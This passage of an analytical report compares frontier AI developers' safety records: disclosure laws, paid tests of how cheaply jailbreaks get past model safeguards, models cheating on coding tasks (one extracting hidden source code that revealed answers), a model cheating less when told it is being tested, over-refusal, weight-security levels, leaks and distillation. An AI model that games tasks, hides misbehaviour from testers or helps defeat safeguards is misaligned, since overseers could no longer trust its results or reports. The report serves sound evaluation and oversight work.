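A large developer that replaced a safety-focused lab would still have to publish safety information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

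The European Union's Code of Practice goes further on outside testing. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, and to send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the underlying law and show in some other way that it does. None of the leading Chinese developers was among the original signatories.

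These rules have probably already changed behaviour. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The effect should be largest for companies like xAI and Meta, which had done the least voluntarily. OpenAI and Google were already doing most of what the laws require, so the laws do less to narrow the gap between them and Anthropic.

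The legal minimum is also low. SB 53 does not specify how safe a model must be, and a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its August rate. European fines are a more serious threat because they can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Mistral still came last in the institute's index after signing the European code.

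Some developers also resist the rules more than others. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied by the deadline, though their summaries varied in depth, while xAI challenged the law in court.

If OpenAI took the lead, the public would still get a system card for each flagship model and some incident reports. But the law would not guarantee that METR staff could monitor unreleased models from inside OpenAI.

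### Is this care or only candour?

Openness and care do not always go together. Google's first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out tests for dangerous abilities that its fuller report included, so the omission did not mean that Google had neglected testing. METR also distinguished between openness and care in the February review at Anthropic, where it thought the evidence was poor but the risk very low.

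But disclosure can make a developer more careful by exposing its mistakes. If Anthropic had kept its reasoning private, nobody outside the company could have found the miscounted survey answer. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report after the review.

Disclosure can also make rivals more careful. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, and that outsiders need much more of the underlying evidence. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn how to train or monitor models safely. These documents rarely contain enough detail to be as helpful as they could be. If Anthropic wants its safety methods to spread, publishing them in usable detail is one of the easiest steps it can take.

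Comparing developers by their embarrassments is also difficult because outside groups have checked some more closely than others. METR caught Anthropic understating its acceleration because Anthropic had given METR the private version of its report. No outside group has published a comparable check of what OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI say about their acceleration. The August report is good evidence that Anthropic's public statements need checking, but it can't show whether other developers' statements are any better.

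## Comparative tests of models' safeguards

Outsiders can test most closed models without relying on the developers' own reports, because the developers sell access to them. In the most direct comparison so far, OpenAI's model resisted misuse as well as Anthropic's did, and Google's did far worse.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how much it costs to get past a model's safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitors meant to stop it from helping with serious harm. In the week of 13 July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four developers' flagship models (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The attacks were attempts to get help with chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

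FAR.AI calls a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one field. An attacker who finds one can reuse it for most questions in that field.

The researchers built a toolkit that automatically combines known methods and tried 1,000 random combinations on each model. They also tried 500 combinations that experts had put together. From the random trials, they estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find one universal jailbreak.

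| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak | Found in 1,000 random combinations | Found in 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | About $58 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | About $278 | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | More than $14,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | More than $14,000 | 0 | 0 |

About one random combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak for Grok, and about one in 56 was for Gemini. When experts chose the combinations, the rates rose to 77% for Grok and 46% for Gemini. An attacker who wanted a universal jailbreak only for hacking could find one for Grok for $24.

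The $14,000 figure is a lower bound. Finding nothing in 1,000 random tries is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, so FAR.AI estimated the least an attacker would probably have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists at all. A longer search that also found nothing would have raised the figure. The test therefore shows that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both have much stronger safeguards than Gemini or Grok, but not which of the two has the stronger ones. Other ways of estimating the costs changed the dollar figures but not the ranking.

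The test also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are more powerful but usually more complex and expensive. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A well-funded group could easily afford $14,000. But FAR.AI sent the models several hundred thousand prompts, and a real attacker who did that might attract attention. OpenAI describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns both within and across conversations.

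### What a change of leader would do to misuse

In a short pause, there is roughly a 75% chance that the lead would pass to OpenAI and a 20% chance that it would pass to Google. OpenAI's safeguards did as well as Anthropic's in this test, so the test gives no reason to expect more misuse if OpenAI took the lead.

Google's model did worse than the company's safety ratings suggested. Google DeepMind came third in the Future of Life Institute's index that same month, close behind OpenAI and far ahead of xAI, but in FAR.AI's test its model was much closer to xAI's. Because the index averages governance, research and openness, a company can easily rank well on it despite having a weak filter.

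A terrorist whom Claude turns away can try Gemini or Grok, so strict safeguards matter most on the most capable model. If Google took the lead with safeguards like those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an attacker could jailbreak the world's most capable model for a few hundred dollars. This is the strongest form of the replacement argument for misuse, though Google is the less likely of the two main successors.

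Anthropic's and OpenAI's good results may be partly due to the US government's interventions in June, as well as to the companies' own care. Fable 5 had returned with its new system for blocking jailbreaks less than two weeks before the test. But FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for the companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the interventions probably don't fully explain the results.

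xAI's record is less encouraging. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, the newer model had about as many as the older one or more.

### Could a successor adopt the same defences?

According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found is of a known type that other developers already defend against. The best safeguards in the test took more than a year of steady investment, but a company starting now would know what to build. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes five kinds of practice that developers use, none of which depends on a secret that only Anthropic has. They include filtering the training data, monitoring use and controlling who gets access.

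This weakens the replacement argument, because Google could fix its safeguards after taking the lead, perhaps after a government order like the one Anthropic received. But the easier the fix is, the worse it looks that Google had not made it by July. Google might reply that a less capable model needs less protection. That would be a fair defence if its model could give attackers little help, but it would be a poor one if Google were about to take the lead.

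More recent results suggest that Google is still behind OpenAI on chemical and biological misuse. The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests on 1 December. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
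| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Small differences in the success rate per attempt add up over many attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 of them would have about a 25% chance of getting past Astra's chemical safeguards at least once, and about 69% with Neon. Attempts are probably not independent, since a model that resists one attack may well resist similar ones. Getting through once is also much less useful than a universal jailbreak, so we can't tell from these figures how much Google has improved since July.

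Google does better against another kind of attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of these attacks. A business that lets agents read its email might reasonably care more about this result than about the chemical one.

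All these results go out of date quickly. Newer versions have replaced all four models in FAR.AI's July test, and a developer can change its filters without releasing a new model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on its test of biological safeguards changed from one day to the next. Results from a single week in July are therefore weak evidence of how a successor would behave after a two-year pause.

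### Refusing too much

A model could do well in FAR.AI's test by refusing nearly every request, including one for help with chemistry homework. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis corrects for this by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse when someone uses common tricks to get round their refusals.

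A model's score is a weighted average of how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. If refusals counted double, for example, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 93.

Needless refusals are a poor form of care. They matter to the replacement argument because they drive away customers, who may move to a laxer competitor, and give the developer's managers a reason to loosen the filters later. A developer that can distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone planning a poisoning can stay strict for longer.

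The first version of the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction, hacking attacks and the abuse of children. It leaves out manipulation and political bias, where people disagree about the right answer. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models on its own computers without separate filters, as an attacker could. A developer that relies heavily on such filters may therefore score worse because it publishes its weights. This is reasonable, since the filters would not stop someone running their own copy.

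### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their outer safeguards for the tests, so the results mostly reflect how the models were trained rather than how good the companies' filters were.

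OpenAI's results were mixed:

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models were the best at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it, slightly ahead of o3. But OpenAI's testers had written these prompts to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, which gave Claude an advantage.
- **Jailbreaks.** The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini overall. In one set of tests they drew level with o3 once OpenAI corrected mistakes by its automatic grader.
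- **Factual questions.** The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less and made up more.
- **Scheming.** o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering than when it did not.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Its favorable finding about o3 is more credible because OpenAI is a competitor.

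OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions because each company knew its own models better and had different access to the other's. Anthropic's researchers called the science of such tests "new and far from mature", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Neither company's models did clearly better. On this evidence, OpenAI's best model was already about as well behaved as Anthropic's a year before FAR.AI's test.

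### Cheating on tasks

Safeguards against misuse are designed to stop people from using a model to do harm. They do little about a model that misbehaves on its own, which is the danger that makes Anthropic worry about losing control of AI. Tests of cheating are somewhat more relevant to that danger, because they measure how often a model given an ordinary task breaks the rules to get a better score.

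In June, before the general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tested the model on its software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

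The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

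METR nevertheless drew some comfort from the result. The misbehaviour was fairly open, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught similar incidents inside the company, which OpenAI then shared with METR. OpenAI had also avoided training the model on its written reasoning in ways that might teach it to hide its intentions. So the cheating counts against the model but partly in favour of the company's monitoring. (As with GPT-5, OpenAI had to approve METR's report, but METR wrote that this did not change its conclusions.)

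By December the ranking had reversed. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated. Faisal lists the results, from which these are taken:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
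| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic may be small. The gap to Grok is far too large to be due to chance. But models from the same company can differ as much as models from competing companies. Claude Opus 5, for example, cheated more than Google's best model did. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

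A low rate may also mean that a model has learned to recognise tests. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice called this work very tentative, as it took a few days and used a single task. On a wider set of tasks, peralice found that Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, although Gray Swan had given both models the same rate.

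METR warned in June that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It added that testing a model before release can't show whether this has happened, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems. METR has had this kind of continuing access at Anthropic since October, but apparently not at OpenAI. Outsiders can therefore more easily find out whether Claude's good behaviour is real than whether GPT's is, even though GPT has the better score.

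## Protection of model weights and internal systems

These safeguards would not work on a stolen model, because the thief could run it without filters or monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing. The thief would also avoid the cost of training. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running a stolen model would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

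Theft matters to the replacement argument because a careful developer whose weights are stolen has done the expensive work for someone who may be far less careful. In the earlier invented example, the successors were on average 2.2 points more dangerous than the leader. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone steals the best model, whoever leads, and that after a theft it no longer matters who trained it. The gap then shrinks to about 1.5 points. It would be wider if the careful leader were also harder to steal from than its successor.

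Theft matters even more when the argument is about China. A government that can steal the best American model does not need to win the race, and every new American model gives it something better to steal.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier companies and in government, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. It then defined five cumulative security levels (SLs) based on which attackers a system could probably stop.

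| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Very few people with access, software that makes copying hard, elite teams hired to attack the system |
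| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for training and research |

Limiting how fast data can leave the system works because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to extract a two-terabyte file, which gives defenders time to notice.

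The experts agreed much more about what criminals can do than about what states can do, so the estimates behind SL4 and SL5 are less certain. RAND thought no company could reach SL5 at the time without help from the national security community. A first draft of a detailed standard for that level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, has since appeared.

### What the developers promise

| Developer and framework | Promise | RAND level |
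|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Maintain or improve its present "ASL-3" protections | Claims none; recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry at higher thresholds |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Layered controls and regular outside audits for models with "High" capability | Names none |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Stronger security as models become more dangerous | Recommends SL2 for models that help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for those that greatly speed up AI research, SL4 for those that automate it |
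| Meta, February 2025 | Protect dangerous models from hacking and theft, in the worst cases as far as is feasible and commercially practicable | Names none |
| xAI, August 2025 | Enough security to stop a motivated attacker who is not backed by a state | Names none; closest to SL3 |

Several of these companies have published fuller frameworks since, so some of the wording may have changed.

Google DeepMind is the only one of the five to build RAND's security levels into its own thresholds, but it presents them as recommendations for the whole field and warns that they achieve little if other developers don't adopt them. Anthropic's current policy similarly recommends SL4 for models that could replace the world's few leading weapons specialists or dramatically speed up research, but the company says it cannot commit to follow such recommendations on its own.

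Anthropic has published more detail than most labs about its controls. In October 2024, it listed those it planned for ASL-3, its third safety level. Employees would get only temporary access to the weights, and would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. The company would also plant fake model weights to catch intruders. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (Anthropic, 2026) sets the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", though the company says it cannot guarantee any particular level of effectiveness.

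xAI's promise sounds about as strong as Anthropic's, although independent reviewers gave xAI some of the lowest safety grades in the industry. Nobody outside the two companies can tell from these sentences which of them would be easier to rob.

### Promises that changed before they applied

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", meaning roughly any employee who has or can request access to the systems that handle the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) announced that the standard had come into force with Claude Opus 4.

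Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also thought that too few employees could steal the weights to change the risk much. That is reasonable if the thief keeps the model, but a single employee who posted the weights online would permanently give everyone an unguarded model. The change also leaves ASL-3 short of RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

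Anthropic's 2025 policy had required protection against theft by states once AI could dramatically accelerate AI research. In a bigger change, the February 2026 rewrite reduced this requirement to a recommendation that the industry meet SL4. Less than nine months later, Anthropic said it had reached a similar capability threshold in its current policy. The old requirement would have applied by then, and might well have forced the company to stop.

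In 2023 Anthropic promised that, once RAND's report was out, it would publish a fuller list of the security measures it had put in place. The LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* complained that the list never appeared. The October 2024 list covered planned measures, and Anthropic did not publish a full report on how it had implemented ASL-3 until May 2025, a year after RAND's report.

Anthropic went beyond what its policy required in November 2026 by delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. In the passage reposted by StanislavKrym, Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay, but that the next generation needed a higher standard than the company had at the time. This amounts to admitting that Anthropic's security was not good enough for the model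 it was about to train.

Anthropic's security may still not be good enough when training resumes in January. The company's target date for a major hardening of its internal systems is 1 July 2027, and it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the planned improvements by then. Yet it thinks AI could fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

Anthropic has made some progress. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, according to its *Previous goals* (2026), it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had put off the physical security to match. It had also begun signing all the text its models produce internally, to check that the output comes from the right weights. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026) reported that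 Anthropic was moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, after its models got into outside systems during tests.

### Known leaks and intrusions

The table lists the main confirmed cases that became public after the start of 2023.

| Developer | When | What got out | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2022–23 | Confidential files on AI chips and supercomputers, copied by the engineer Linwei Ding | US indictment in March 2024; a jury convicted Ding in January 2026 |
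| Meta | March 2023 | The weights of LLaMA, a model it had shared with selected researchers | Someone posted them online |
| OpenAI | March 2023 | Some users' chat titles and payment details, because of a bug | OpenAI announced it within days |
| OpenAI | Early 2023 | Employees' discussions of AI designs, read by a hacker on an internal forum | The New York Times in July 2024; OpenAI had told its staff in April 2023 |
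| Anthropic | January 2024 | Some customers' names and account balances, sent to an outsider by a contractor | Anthropic told the customers |
| xAI | March–April 2025 | A working key to private Grok models, posted by an employee | The security site KrebsOnSecurity |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | Names and email addresses of business users, taken from a supplier | OpenAI announced it that month |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of Mythos | Fortune found them on an open server |
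| Anthropic | March 2026 | About half a million lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool | An outside researcher noticed; Anthropic blamed human error |

Bloomberg also reported in April 2026 that a small group had gained access to Mythos itself through a supplier, and Anthropic said it was investigating. The group could use the model but did not get its weights. This was still embarrassing because Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public over its hacking ability.

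Meta had the clearest known leak of a leading model's weights. RAND counts a leak from Mistral in early 2024 as arguably a second. No developer has confirmed the theft of a closed flagship model. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. State hackers also tend to go undetected inside a system for years.

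Most of the cases in the table involved employees, suppliers or mistakes rather than sophisticated hacking. They are failures at the level of SL2 or SL3, and Anthropic had two of them in one month. But counting them is a poor way to rank the companies, because journalists scrutinize some companies more than others, and a company with poor monitoring may never discover its own losses.

The law won't necessarily require companies to report stolen weights. Under California's SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company could lose its best model to a foreign government without having to report the theft as such an incident. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that any theft of a covered model's weights should count. The European code already calls for its signatories to report such a theft within five days.

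### Distillation

A rival can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

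OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress in February 2026 that DeepSeek was still distilling American models and disguising where its requests came from. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It later attributed more exchanges to Alibaba than to all three combined.

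Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other firms. It also said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The account is specific enough to be credible, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, and it has a commercial interest in making the accusation.

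The three companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, China's embassy in Washington rejected it. DeepSeek's researchers responded to an earlier accusation in 2025, writing in *Nature* that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages they used contained some.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that 150,000 exchanges could have made much difference to DeepSeek. He seems right about a whole model, but less so about a single skill. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to teach its R1 model's reasoning to much smaller models, with very good results. Compared with that figure, the numbers of exchanges for MiniMax and Alibaba are large.

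Better protection of weights does not prevent distillation, which requires only a customer account. To limit distillation, developers have to detect coordinated accounts and hide the model's detailed reasoning. In October 2024 Anthropic removed protection against distillation from its ASL-2 security standard, saying that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough for it to matter. A distilled copy may acquire the original's skills without its refusals, and most of the companies accused of distillation publish their weights. A careful leading developer may therefore be helping less careful ones build more capable models, even if nobody steals its weights. The same would be true of OpenAI if it led, so distillation weakens the case for having any particular company in the lead.

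### What an audit would have to show

Very little of this evidence allows a comparison between labs. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting weights, so the Future of Life Institute looks instead at how they test their models' hacking abilities, which doesn't show how well the weights are protected. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, notes that the companies' actual security levels are not public either. The speaker said some weights still sat on researchers' laptops, which would fall short of SL2.

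A useful audit would test whether someone can steal the weights. The auditors would hire an elite team, give it plenty of money and an ordinary employee's login, and ask it to extract a decoy file as large as a real model. They would also need to find every copy of the weights and search the logs for signs of earlier break-ins.

The search would have to include the cloud companies whose data centres hold the models. Some of their employees can physically reach the machines, and outsiders have questioned whether Anthropic's standard covers those employees. An Anthropic employee replied that, as far as they knew, it did, though they had not followed all the details of the vetting. An auditor could settle whether the standard covers them.

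The auditors could publish the RAND level each company reached without revealing how to break in. Neither OpenAI's promise of regular audits nor Anthropic's yearly check on its procedures commits the company to publishing such a result. To compare the companies for the replacement argument, the same team would have to test Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If Anthropic reached SL3 and OpenAI only SL2, that would be a reason to prefer Anthropic in the lead, at least for protection against criminals and insiders. If both fell short of SL4, neither could count on preventing a determined state from stealing its best model.

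Even a lab that protects its model weights well may leave the know-how behind its models exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is also in code, documents and people's heads, and that a thief can learn some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

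## Incident records: harm to users and misuse

OpenAI appears in more public reports of AI harm than Anthropic does, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI is less careful, because ChatGPT has far more users than Claude and journalists watch it more closely. Individual cases are more informative, because they sometimes show what a company knew and how fast it acted. In those cases, xAI looks careless, Meta looks bad on child safety, and OpenAI's record is mixed.

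### How the databases work

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news reports about AI failures and abuses. Its founder, Sean McGregor, began work on it in 2018 and modeled it on aviation's accident records. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event into one incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) quotes the definition of an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" involving an AI system, so an entry may rest on an unproven allegation. The editors record both the developer, which built the system, and the deployer, which put it to use. The database held 962 incidents in March 2025 and 1,200 that October, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

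MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label each incident in the database by cause, type of risk and severity, and adds no cases of its own. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) explains that the severity ratings cover ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy, and separate direct harm from indirect and inferred harm. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* says the researchers have only spot-checked the labels and have not completed a systematic validation.

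### Counts by developer

An older version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Alleged Developers*, attributes 14% of incidents to OpenAI and 10% to Meta, the highest shares among named developers. The developer is unknown in almost half of all incidents.

The 14% and 10% are shares of the incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers since 2015, and "unknown" is probably one of the ten. If it weren't, the other eight would have to average 9.5% each, just below Meta's 10%. If it is, OpenAI accounts for about a quarter of the incidents in that group whose developer is known.

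Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three databases and found 9,001 incidents between 2016 and early September 2026. Of the companies that file US securities reports, only Alphabet, Google's parent, had more incidents than OpenAI. Among companies that don't file them, OpenAI came first, followed by TikTok, Anthropic and X, the social network that merged with xAI in 2025. Alphabet's total covers everything the group runs, including its search engine and presumably Waymo's driverless cars, so it says little about Gemini. (A Claude model classified the incidents, which is worth knowing when Anthropic is one of the companies counted. It agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100.)

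### Why the counts mislead

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of incidents depends on how likely people are to report an event, how much they use the system, and how often using it causes harm. Of these, only the rate of harm has much to do with how careful a lab is.

The databases also give very different events the same weight. On the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page, an entry with 46 reports concerns a mass shooting at Florida State University, which ChatGPT allegedly helped the accused man plan. OpenAI denies responsibility. Another entry in the database, with one report, concerns a Canadian engineering firm's $3,500 billing dispute with Anthropic, which a customer-support chatbot allegedly prolonged. Each counts as one incident. The OECD's monitor, which gathers news stories automatically,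 even labelled a short service outage as an incident in *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026).

The kind of product also affects whether its developer is identified. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, who said that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, the reports name Meta but not the tool that made the scam. Allmendinger and colleagues found no company named in 1,706 of 3,828 misuse incidents, or 45%. Open-weight models are probably over-represented among these, because OpenAI or Anthropic can trace an abuse to a customer's account, but nobody has such a record when a criminal runs a downloaded model.

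Companies also raise their own incident counts when they disclose misuse. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1201* is based on a report in which Anthropic described criminals using Claude for extortion and ransomware. Another entry, on the database's *openai users* page, comes from OpenAI's announcement that it had banned accounts running covert influence campaigns, probably from China. A company that never looked for such abuse would have no entries like these. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that the two companies' disclosures depend on how much each invests in detection, and that the disclosures include harms the companies prevented.

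Companies have a strong reason not to be candid. McGregor (2026) points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company's written record of the harm its AI has done could become evidence in a lawsuit against it. The private records are evidently much larger than the public ones. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, more than the total number of incidents of every kind in the three databases.

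### A rough rate per user

Dividing by the number of users removes one of these distortions. The available figures allow a comparison between OpenAI and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Although Character.AI is not a frontier developer, the comparison shows how much the kind of product matters.

Character.AI had about 45 million monthly users in 2025. By the end of that year it faced at least five lawsuits over harm to children, or about one for every 9 million users, and it settled them in 2026. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, so at the same rate OpenAI would have faced about 94 such suits.

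ChatGPT almost certainly had far fewer recorded cases per user than Character.AI. Mengesha and colleagues found only eight individual American cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 2025, across all chatbots. Even if all eight had involved ChatGPT, its rate would be one for every 106 million users, about a twelfth of Character.AI's.

This calculation has serious weaknesses. It compares lawsuits with news reports, and monthly users with weekly ones. Most cases never reach the news, and a grieving parent is more likely to sue when the victim is a child. Character.AI's users may also spend much longer in conversation. But OpenAI's true number would have to be nearly twelve times the database's figure for the two rates to be equal. OpenAI therefore seems to have had the lower rate of this kind of harm, despite having far more incidents overall.

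A similar calculation for Anthropic and OpenAI would be more useful, but it would need comparable figures on how many people use Claude and how many of them seek emotional support.

Rates can also move in the opposite direction from counts. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.3 million people a week at December's user numbers. From this and other figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm Americans had with chatbots, and in how many the chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it:

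| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

The entries rose sixfold while the share of bad responses fell by almost half. The direction of change is more credible than the estimated totals, which are probably too high because they apply failure rates from deliberately difficult test conversations to ordinary ones and assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT.

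### ChatGPT, suicide and violence

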